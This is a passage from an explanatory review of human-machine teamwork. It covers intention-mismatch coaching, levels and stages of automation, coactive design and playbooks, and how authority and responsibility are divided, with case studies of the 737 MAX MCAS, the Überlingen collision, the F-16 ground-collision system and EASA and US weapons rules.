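To learn both parts of the model, Seo and colleagues had 40 people play two games with a robot teammate and mark where they were heading. In one game, the pair had to work together to carry each of three heavy boxes to a truck. In the other, they had to rescue seven flood victims from three sites, where some rescues required both of them and others went faster if they split up. The players could see only part of the scene and could not communicate.

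Different intentions are not always a problem, as the flood game shows, so the coach needs a way to decide when to interrupt. Let *g*₀ be the score it expects if both teammates carry on with their present intentions, and *g*₁ the score it expects if they adopt the best combination. With *c* as the cost of an interruption and δ as a safety margin, it pauses the game and recommends the better plan when

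*g*₁ − *g*₀ > *c* + δ

In the box game, the score was 150 minus the number of time steps taken, *c* was 1 and δ was 5. When the two players are walking toward different boxes, the coach intervenes if agreeing on one would save ten steps, but not if it would save only four. STEAM used much the same reasoning to decide whether a message was worth sending, but its pilots knew their own goals, whereas the coach has to infer everyone's.

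Seo and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 60 new people, each paired with a robot, and gave half of them the coach. The results were:

| Game | With coach | Without coach | Average number of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes (score, after deducting the cost of interruptions) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood rescue (victims saved, out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in the box game and 3.3 in the flood game. One complained that a suggestion came a bit late and made them waste a few moves.

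The trial shows that the Socratic coach works as a whole, but not that detecting mismatches is the reason. The coach could see the entire scene, so its recommendations drew on information the players lacked. A live map might have helped them as much. A useful test would compare Socratic with a coach that gives equally good advice at fixed intervals without inferring anyone's intentions. The coach also dealt only with misunderstandings about which box or site to go to next, although two people heading for the same place can still misunderstand each other's reasons for going there.

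Programs will need richer examples of human thinking to detect misunderstandings. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 pairs of people as one guided the other in copying a route onto a map. Afterwards, the participants replayed their session and labelled each of 2,987 actions with what they had thought the team's goal was, what they had thought their partner intended, and why they had acted. Six language models tried to predict these labels. Each was right about the follower's view of the guide at least 67% of the time, but about the guide's own reasons only 23% to 33% of the time. Even the higher scores are less impressive than they look, because in most cases participants had recorded only that their partner understood and was aligned with them. A program that always gave that answer would often be right, but would miss every misunderstanding.

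### Records that go out of date

In most of these experiments, people worked with a machine for less than a day. When people and software agents work together for months, they rely on written records such as goals, plans and specifications. Lindley and colleagues argue that this creates a problem, because a record stays the same while its meaning for the work changes. A goal set in March may be obsolete by June, and an agent that finds it in a file has no obvious way to tell.

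They describe teamwork over such periods as a cycle. A team *builds* enough shared understanding to start and *acts* on it. Its members' interpretations then *drift* apart, partly because their own actions have changed the situation, until the team *rebuilds* its shared understanding. The stages often overlap. Drift can be harmless or even useful, since members with different expertise should see some things differently. It does damage when members form incompatible expectations about something they depend on each other for.

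One case is a small scientific team that used AI agents to analyse biological data. The team kept notes, definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. Before an analysis, the team met to answer an agent's questions, one at a time, about what they wanted. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question and discovered that they disagreed. The team then wrote the agreed answers into a specification that the agents worked from.

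These sessions were what Clark and Brennan call grounding, and they worked well for the people who attended. But the plentiful documents the team collected didn't give a usable account of its reasoning. Much of the discussion that produced the agreement never reached the specification, and when one specialist passed an agent's analysis to another, the recipient could often see what the agent had done but not why. Nothing in the repository alerted members to changes, and agents didn't reliably bring up earlier work when it was relevant.

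Rebuilding takes time, so teams can't do it constantly. Lindley and colleagues recommend it before what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. They also suggest recording the reasons for important decisions. Like a commander's intent, a recorded reason lets later readers judge whether an instruction still applies.

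Deciding when to rebuild involves the same trade-off as in STEAM and Socratic, but the framework doesn't quantify it, so a team has to judge how uncertain a record is and how serious a mistake would be. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework on new teams to see whether it helps. They developed it partly from three small cases, one of them their own workplace, so those cases illustrate the framework without confirming it.

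There is firmer evidence that writing things down is not enough. Programmers often give coding agents a context file with background and instructions for a project. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that these files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. A particular file may still contain information that an agent could not have found in the code. But the agent has to process the whole file, including instructions that no longer apply, so a team that keeps adding to it without removing anything will pay more for increasingly unreliable guidance.

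## How are roles divided between people and machines?

A team with an up-to-date shared understanding still has to decide who does what. A 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, gave the oldest systematic answer by comparing people and machines skill by skill. Researchers have since argued about whether to start with such a comparison.

### Fitts's list

The report compared people and machines in 11 statements. People were supposed to be better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, inferring general rules from particular cases, and using judgement. Machines were supposed to be better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

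A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. In the drone crew, the program would hold the aircraft steady and the photographer would judge the pictures.

Some entries in the list are outdated. For instance, computers now store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember. Fitts and his co-authors expected this, and warned that they could not foresee what machines would eventually do. The list's main weakness, which updating the entries would not fix, is that it compares people and machines one task at a time and leaves out the work of fitting the tasks together.

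Suppose the drone's pilot program can calculate a suitable height for a photograph in 2 seconds, while the photographer needs 8. The rule assigns the job to the program. But only the photographer knows the camera settings. If the program needs 5 seconds to get the settings and the photographer needs another 5 to check the answer, the job takes 12 seconds. If the photographer does the calculation alone and spends 2 seconds sending the result, the job takes 10, so the crew is slower when it uses the program, even though the program calculates faster.

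Giving a task to a machine also changes the work that remains, as Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex systems, argued in 2002. Someone has to set the machine up, watch it and deal with the cases it can't handle, and the list of what people and machines each do better includes none of these jobs. Defenders of the list reply that an engineer must still decide whether to automate a function, and that advice to make machines good teammates doesn't settle that decision. They have a point, since the comparison is enough when one party can't do a task at all, but it is much less useful when both can do part of it.

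### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, allowed for shares between all and nothing. Their scale has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person gets no help, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Some of the steps between look small. Suppose a program that controls the drone's camera wants to zoom in:

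- **Level 5:** it zooms only if the photographer approves.
- **Level 6:** it gives the photographer ten seconds to object, and then zooms.
- **Level 7:** it zooms at once and tells the photographer afterwards.

If a photographer is too busy to answer, a machine at level 5 does not act because it needs approval, while a machine at level 6 goes ahead because nobody has vetoed the action. Much of a person's practical authority can therefore depend on what the machine does when the person doesn't respond.

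A single scale still leaves out which part of the job the machine is doing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A machine can have a different level at each. *What to Automate* (2013) calls the stage the "type" of automation, to keep it separate from the level. Here is a rough rating of the drone's pilot program:

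| Stage | What the program does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the flight instruments, but learns about targets and camera needs from messages | Medium |
| Analysing it | Works out where the aircraft is and what the next manoeuvre requires | High |
| Deciding | Picks the manoeuvres, within the navigator's route and limits and after negotiating height and speed with the photographer | Medium |
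| Acting | Flies the aircraft | High |

Averaging these ratings would hide what the crew most needs to know, which is that the program can operate the controls without help but depends on its teammates for much of its information and some of its decisions.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers hoped that levels and stages would also predict how well people and machines perform together. The best-known prediction, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation will improve routine performance but make people cope worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

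In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a larger share of a stage, helps at a later stage, or both. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the results rose or fell with that ranking.

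More automation usually helped routine performance, with an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments tested what happened when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. In these, performance fell on average as automation rose (−0.34), though only five of the nine had results in the predicted direction. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation rose, with an average of −0.29.

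The trade-off looked sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the figure for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the figure for breakdowns fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and so ready to take over. If so, a drone photographer who picks targets from a highlighted map would cope better with a fault than one whose program picks the targets. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on little evidence.

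Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these experiments reveal little about skilled work. Only four of the 18 used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the four, worse in another and not clearly different in the other two. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown, and it found no effect.

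*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator, with different amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as the effect predicts.

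Members of Onnasch's group replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedures kept working. The awareness questionnaire covered which readings were important, but not what the readings were. The experimenters also did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance at failure. When asked directly, the operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

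The objection about the valve is the most serious, since a machine that helps people manage faults should help when a fault occurs. The reply weakens the evidence against the lumberjack effect among experts but provides no evidence that the effect occurs in them. The effect is reasonably well supported for people briefly trained on laboratory tasks, and it remains an open possibility for professionals, who have a far better mental model to fall back on.

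Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a US aviation report on airlines that had trained pilots to think of cockpit automation as a series of levels. Several airlines later dropped this approach because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

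Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that systems that write text and code automate all four stages of the scheme together, for people with no training and in any subject. Someone who asks for a reply to a complaint, for example, may get the relevant facts, an interpretation, a decision and a finished letter at once. The classic experiments used people who had learned one bounded task, so Pak and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the effects they found will persist, grow or change form.

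### Starting from interdependence

Levels-of-automation schemes describe how much of a task a machine takes over and leave the person with the rest. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, begins with what the person and the machine need from each other.

Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency or self-direction. A self-sufficient robot can do a task without help, and a self-directed robot is free to do it without outside control. Designers who followed Fitts mostly worked on self-sufficiency. Later designers who let a robot's autonomy vary during the work mostly adjusted its self-direction. A robot could have plenty of both and still be a poor partner, just as a musician who plays a piece well alone may struggle to play it as a duet.

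For joint work, Johnson and colleagues require a machine to be aware of how its work depends on others', to take this into account when it acts, and to have the abilities that the dependence calls for. Each of these abilities must match something a teammate needs or can offer. For example, a pilot program must be able to report the aircraft's position to a navigator who needs it, and to accept a suggestion from a photographer who could help choose a height. Designers often leave out the ability to accept this kind of help, and build a machine that either does the whole job or gives it all back.

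In 2014 Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues developed the approach into a design method with three requirements:

- **Observability:** teammates can see the relevant parts of each other's state, knowledge and progress.
- **Predictability:** they can foresee each other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** they can influence what the others do, and accept influence in return.

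To find out what these mean for a particular job, a designer breaks it into subtasks and works out who can do each one and who could help. A simplified version for photographing a target might look like this:

| Subtask | Who can do it alone | Who can do it, or do it better, with help | What the helper must see | What the helper must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | Nobody | Pilot program, helped by the navigator | The aircraft's position and planned route | The next waypoint and the limits on height and speed |
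| Choose a height and speed for the picture | Nobody | Pilot program, helped by the photographer | The height and speed the program intends to use | Either value, before the aircraft descends |
| Hold that height and speed | Pilot program | Pilot program, helped by the photographer | The actual height and speed | Whether to continue or go round again |
| Take the picture | Photographer | Photographer, helped by the pilot program | When the photographer is ready | The timing of the next turn |
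| Judge the picture | Photographer | An image-checking program, helped by the photographer | The picture and the program's verdict | The verdict |

Under Fitts's rule, the program would fly and the photographer would operate the camera. That division is sensible, but a designer could not learn from the rule that neither can choose the height alone, or that the display should show the height the program *intends* to use. If it showed the current height, the photographer would see the mistake only after the descent had begun.

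When the photographer takes the picture, the machine is the helper. The program needs information about when the photographer is ready so that it doesn't turn too soon. A scale of automation doesn't capture this kind of help, because the program isn't taking over any of the photographer's work. The table also shows where the crew has a fallback. If the image-checking program fails, the photographer can judge the picture alone, but if the messages between the photographer and the pilot program fail, nobody can choose the height properly. The crew could set a default height before take-off for this case.

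Predictability doesn't have its own column, but the photographer relies on it throughout. Adjusting the camera for 1,500 feet would be pointless if the program might switch to a different altitude during the descent.

### Calling a play

Once a designer has built these connections, the person still needs a quick way to use them. Steering a machine move by move takes too much attention, and giving it only a goal leaves too much unspecified. Teams in sports such as American football solve this problem with a playbook. The players have learned a set of named plans, so one of them can call a plan in a word or two and then change a detail.

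Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman applied this to machines in 2007 with a system they called Playbook. The person and the machine share a model of the work in which each large task breaks down into smaller ones. The person can assign a task at any level and constrain as much or as little of it as necessary. A planning program then fills in the rest, or reports that it can't satisfy the constraints.

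For example, the navigator might call "photograph the bridge" and add "from the west", "finish before noon" and "stay above 1,000 feet". The program would choose the route, the speed and the exact height. If cloud hid the bridge from above 1,000 feet, the program would report the conflict and the navigator could relax the height limit. A navigator with more time, or less confidence in the program, could set the whole route by hand. The person therefore sets the level of automation separately for each detail when giving an order.

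Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005 using RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could send the robots to particular points, call automated plays such as attacking or defending, or mix the two. People succeeded more often and finished sooner when they could use both methods than when they were limited to one. The plays saved time, and the direct commands let people deal with situations that the plays handled badly.

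The game tested the benefit of flexible control more than the full playbook idea, because its plays were simple and participants could not constrain them in much detail. A playbook also works only if the person's understanding of each play matches what the machine will do. If the navigator thinks "photograph the bridge" includes a second pass and the program's version doesn't, using the short command will quickly lead to a misunderstanding.

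### Shifting roles with workload

With a playbook, the person has to decide what to delegate, which is hardest to do well when they are overloaded. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the division of work. It might take over a task when the person becomes too busy and give it back when their workload drops. *What to Automate* supports this approach by attributing many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fixed the type and level of automation in advance.

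A system that does this needs to measure how the person is coping. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the origins of the idea and review ways to classify an operator's state.

Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser used performance on one of the person's own tasks in a 2009 experiment. Participants supervised uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. They had to identify targets in the aircraft's pictures, plan routes for the ground vehicles, answer messages and notice changes on a map. Each worked under three arrangements:

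- They did everything by hand.
- A program always helped to identify targets.
- The program helped only if the person's success at noticing map changes fell below a set threshold.

With either constant help or help triggered by their performance, people noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and reported a lower workload than when they worked manually. Performance-triggered help led people to notice more changes and report a lower workload than constant help did. Performance on the map task both triggered this help and was used to measure its success, which could make it look more effective than it was, but the lower workload is harder to explain that way.

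When roles shift, people must keep track of who is doing what, a burden that this experiment was too short to show fully. If the program stops identifying targets and doesn't clearly signal the change, the photographer may go on relying on it, as the crew of Flight 401 relied on the autopilot. Calling a play avoids this problem because the person makes the change, but it takes attention that a busy person may not have. As a compromise, the system can propose a change and let the person accept it, although even a proposal is an interruption.

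### What makes a machine a team player

All these methods assume that a machine can do more than its own tasks. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues, including Bradshaw and Woods, set out ten challenges that designers would have to meet before a machine could count as a team player. In terms of what the machine must do, they are:

1. Enter into a "basic compact", the usually unspoken agreement to work toward the common goal and keep common ground in repair.
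2. Model what teammates intend and are doing, including whether they are in difficulty.
3. Be predictable to its teammates, and be able to predict them.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret the signals that teammates give about theirs.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Plan together with people, and treat the plan as open to revision.
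9. Help to manage attention, so that teammates notice what is important without constant interruptions.
10. Help to keep down the cost of coordinating.

The program that piloted the drone met only some of these requirements. It could accept direction and report its status, but it could not identify in time what its teammates needed, and they had to fit their messages to its template.

The requirements can also conflict. A program that reports every change of status makes its intentions obvious, but it sends its teammates too many messages, as the most talkative helicopter pilots did. A designer therefore has to consider the ten requirements together, because improving one may make another worse.

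Klein and colleagues based these ten research challenges on how people coordinate. They did not test whether machines that met all ten would improve a team's results. The basic compact is the hardest to verify, because a program that keeps to it in a few successful missions may still break it in situations its designers did not foresee.

### What levels and interdependence are each good for

Because a level is a short description, researchers can use it to compare experiments on radar screens and nuclear plants and look for a common pattern. Regulators and buyers can use levels to compare products quickly, as the six levels of driving automation allow for cars, although Jamieson and Skraaning note that those levels exclude features such as automatic emergency braking. Designers can also use the four stages early on as a warning to take particular care when a machine starts to choose actions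 that a person used to choose.

Coactive design gives engineers more specific guidance than levels of automation do, because each row of an interdependence table specifies at least one display or control, while an instruction such as "increase the automation to level 6" specifies none. The method takes more work, since the table grows with every subtask and every possible helper, and it makes few numerical predictions that an experiment could refute. Its best-known success came in 2013, when Johnson's team won a simulated disaster-response contest for robots with software it had designed using the method. The result shows that the method can produce a strong system, but a contest can't separate the method's contribution from the team's skill.

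A designer can use both the stages and the table. Suppose the drone's builders want the program to choose the height for each picture without asking. In terms of the stages, the program would then be deciding, and a person who no longer makes the choice may be slow to notice a bad one. The table shows that the builders could address this by displaying the intended height before the descent and letting the photographer change it.

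## Who should have the final say, and who answers for the result?

When two teammates disagree and have no time to negotiate, one of them needs the final say. Suppose the drone's pilot program starts its descent to 1,500 feet, and the photographer sees a radio mast ahead and tells it to stop descending. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the program must obey. If the aircraft hits the mast, investigators and perhaps a court will have to decide who answers for it.

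### Matching authority to ability

The engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues proposed a test for such arrangements. For each part of the job, they require that

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should have the right to do something they can't do properly, or have to answer for something they had no right to decide. Responsibility should not exceed control either, so whoever exercised more control should carry more of the blame. Ability includes time and equipment as well as skill, so an expert photographer with one second to react lacks the ability to stop a descent that takes three seconds to stop.

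If the program may choose its own height but has a faulty altimeter, its authority exceeds its ability, and it can fly into the ground without breaking a rule. If the photographer must answer for every crash but has no right to stop a descent, responsibility exceeds authority. A stop button helps only if the photographer has time to press it. If the program descends too fast for that, the photographer still answers for a crash that nobody in that position could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the system's makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision.

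Flemisch and colleagues also separate the right to control something from the right to change who controls it. If the pilot program had only the first right, it could fly the aircraft and suggest that a person take over, but it could not take control or give it up on its own. Designers, managers and regulators assign most of these rights before a mission starts, so they may share responsibility for an accident even if they were not there.

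The test is more a checklist than a calculation, because nobody can measure ability and responsibility on the same scale. Designers sometimes deliberately choose an arrangement that fails it. In HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, the car could take control in an emergency if the driver was too slow or had fallen asleep. The driver could still take control back, despite being less able than the car at that moment, because the law required that drivers always be able to override the machine.

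The parties also need to know how they have divided control. If each believes the other has it, nobody is in control, as happened on Flight 401, and if both believe they have it, their inputs conflict. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) therefore recommends that designers first make people's and machines' mental models consistent, and then match ability, authority, control and responsibility.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

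Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

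On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' report, MCAS then pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the trim switches on the control column. MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot released those switches, and the captain had to counter it more than 20 times. He then gave the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

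Small corrections failed because the uncorrected movement added up. One activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, three activations would leave the stabiliser 3 degrees further toward nose-down than before the first.

The crew of Flight 610 could have stopped MCAS completely with two cutout switches between the seats. Another crew had done so in the same aircraft the night before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Flight 610 crew had to work out what was wrong while a stall warning shook the control column and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later pointed out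 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault that caused the other alarms.

By the time of the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them, but the switches also disconnected the electric trim, so the crew had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

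MCAS had far more authority than its abilities justified. It relied on one sensor, so it could not distinguish a real danger from a broken instrument, yet it could keep moving the stabiliser until the pilots were unable to hold the nose up. Boeing had made the pilots the safeguard against an MCAS failure, but it had not told the first crew that the system existed or made sure that the second crew could physically undo what it did.

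The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

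### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was running two workstations alone, and technicians had taken part of the conflict-warning system out of service. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. It had no control over either aircraft.

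The German investigators' report gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports that it is following TCAS, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

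The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or if both had followed the controller. TCAS would have sent them in opposite directions. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the 757 would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Both crews' choices were understandable, because the Tupolev operator's manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid, while the 757's crew had learned to follow TCAS. The investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

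In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but they must follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS must stop giving that aircraft instructions to climb or descend. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. Three of them were managers who had accepted the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night. Their convictions fit the idea that responsibility should follow the power to arrange the work.

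### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, when acceleration drains blood from the brain. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed a system that can fly the aircraft away from the ground by itself. The Air Force began installing it in F-16s in 2014.

The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when the path is about to lose its safe margin above the ground. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Markers on the pilot's display move toward each other as the recovery approaches, and a conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch.

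In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft dived at supersonic speed while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student woke up and flew home. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

Its developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They put its main purpose last because real emergencies are rare. If one flight in 100,000 needs rescuing and the system wrongly intervenes in one flight in 1,000, it will take control from competent pilots about 100 times for every pilot it saves. Pilots on low-level missions would soon switch it off. The developers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up.

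### Why one machine helped and another did harm

People could overrule the machine in all three cases, so the right to cancel can't explain the different results. The cases differ more in these respects:

| | MCAS, original version | TCAS at Überlingen | F-16 recovery system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it detects danger | One sensor | Signals from the other aircraft | Position, flight path and a terrain map |
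| What it does | Moves the stabiliser, again and again | Gives spoken instructions | Makes one short recovery, then stops |
| What people knew | Nothing before the first crash | Conflicting rules about whom to obey | When it acts and what it will do |
| What cancelling takes | Finding the cause, then heavy work by hand | Ignoring the instruction | Pressing a switch |

Good detection comes first, because without it every other safeguard has to make up for a machine that acts on false information. But at Überlingen, TCAS detected the danger correctly and gave sound advice, and the aircraft still collided. The design of TCAS depended on both crews obeying, and nobody had made sure they would. The F-16 system doesn't depend on two crews cooperating, because it involves only one pilot, who may be unconscious.

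A short, fixed action is also easier for a pilot to accept than an open-ended one. An F-16 pilot who feels the aircraft roll upright knows what is happening and that it will end within seconds. The nose of the Lion Air aircraft kept dropping for no reason the crew knew of, so they could not tell when it would stop.

Three cases can't show how much each feature contributes, and the F-16 system's job is easier in one respect because mountains stay at their mapped positions. Boeing's redesign is informative because it changed these features on the same aircraft, by adding a second sensor, ending the repeated activations and limiting the force that pilots must overcome.

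### Should a person always have a veto?

Many designers hold that a person must always have final authority over a machine. One argument is that someone must be accountable for the result, and a court can't punish software. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, since neither chose the act. If a person approves each attack, that person can be held responsible. Others add that a person ought to have to make the decision to kill someone, however accurate the machine is.

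Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), drawing on a mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

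Ramos thinks software might have spotted contradictions in those reports, and wants machines to inform such decisions but never make them. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But in a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos believes computers by their nature lack the understanding of context needed to tell which.

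The story is better evidence for human accountability than for human accuracy. A trained officer with authority, time and several sources of information still got it wrong, but having a human decide guaranteed that somebody answered for the mistake. Tests could settle whether a machine would make more such mistakes, at least for particular weapons and places, so the claim that computers can never judge these scenes is the weakest part of the argument.

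Speed is the main argument on the other side. An unconscious pilot can't approve a recovery, and a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. Requiring approval would leave the machine idle, and a right to object means little if the machine acts before anyone can assess the situation. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, after its computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had the final say, but only about a minute to use it, and British investigators noted that its training had taught it to react quickly and trust the system. (Driving regulations try to avoid a similar trap by giving drivers a minimum time to take over.)

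Airbus and Boeing have answered this question differently for decades. In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners won't let pilots exceed certain limits, such as the angle at which the wing stalls, however hard they pull. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limit, but pilots can still exceed it by using more force. Airbus's design protects against a panicked pilot, while Boeing's allows for an emergency that the engineers didn't foresee. Both kinds of aircraft have good safety records, so neither approach has proved clearly better.

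Even when the machine has the final say, designers can reduce the harm by handling the transfer of control well. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* argues that in critical situations, the way control passes between driver and car can improve how they work together, even if the car has final authority. It proposes adjusting how much control each has to suit the situation, so that the driver does not lose all control at once.

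A veto over each action makes sense when a person has the time and information to use it. Otherwise, it is better to give them authority over an earlier decision, such as where and for how long the machine may act alone. With the F-16 system, the Air Force decided which dangers justify a recovery and tested the system on that basis, and nobody approves individual recoveries. Responsibility then has to move to the earlier decision too. A commander who switches on a defensive weapon in crowded airspace should answer for that choice, and an operator with ten seconds to object should answer for much less.

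### How current rules divide authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave with the person. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning uses six classes:

| Class | The system's part in the work | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B. Assistance | Helps the user to choose an action | Full |
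| 2A. Cooperation | Makes decisions and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B. Collaboration | Makes decisions and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A. Advanced automation | Works alone, but a person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B. Advanced automation | Works alone, and nobody can override it | None |

Cooperation and collaboration differ in what teammates must share. A cooperating system helps the user reach the user's own goal, following a division of tasks fixed in advance, and does not need shared situation awareness. In collaboration, the person and the system work toward a joint goal and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go, so EASA expects them to share situation awareness and communicate well. The drone's pilot program would be cooperating if it flew at whatever height the photographer typed in, and collaborating if the two worked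 out the height together.

EASA's detailed guidance covers only the first four classes and is not itself binding. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, a first step toward rules. The scheme also leaves a gap because it focuses on machine learning. It would not have covered MCAS, which was conventional software, even though MCAS took more authority from its pilots than many machine-learning systems would.

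The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 version). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to use the weapon.

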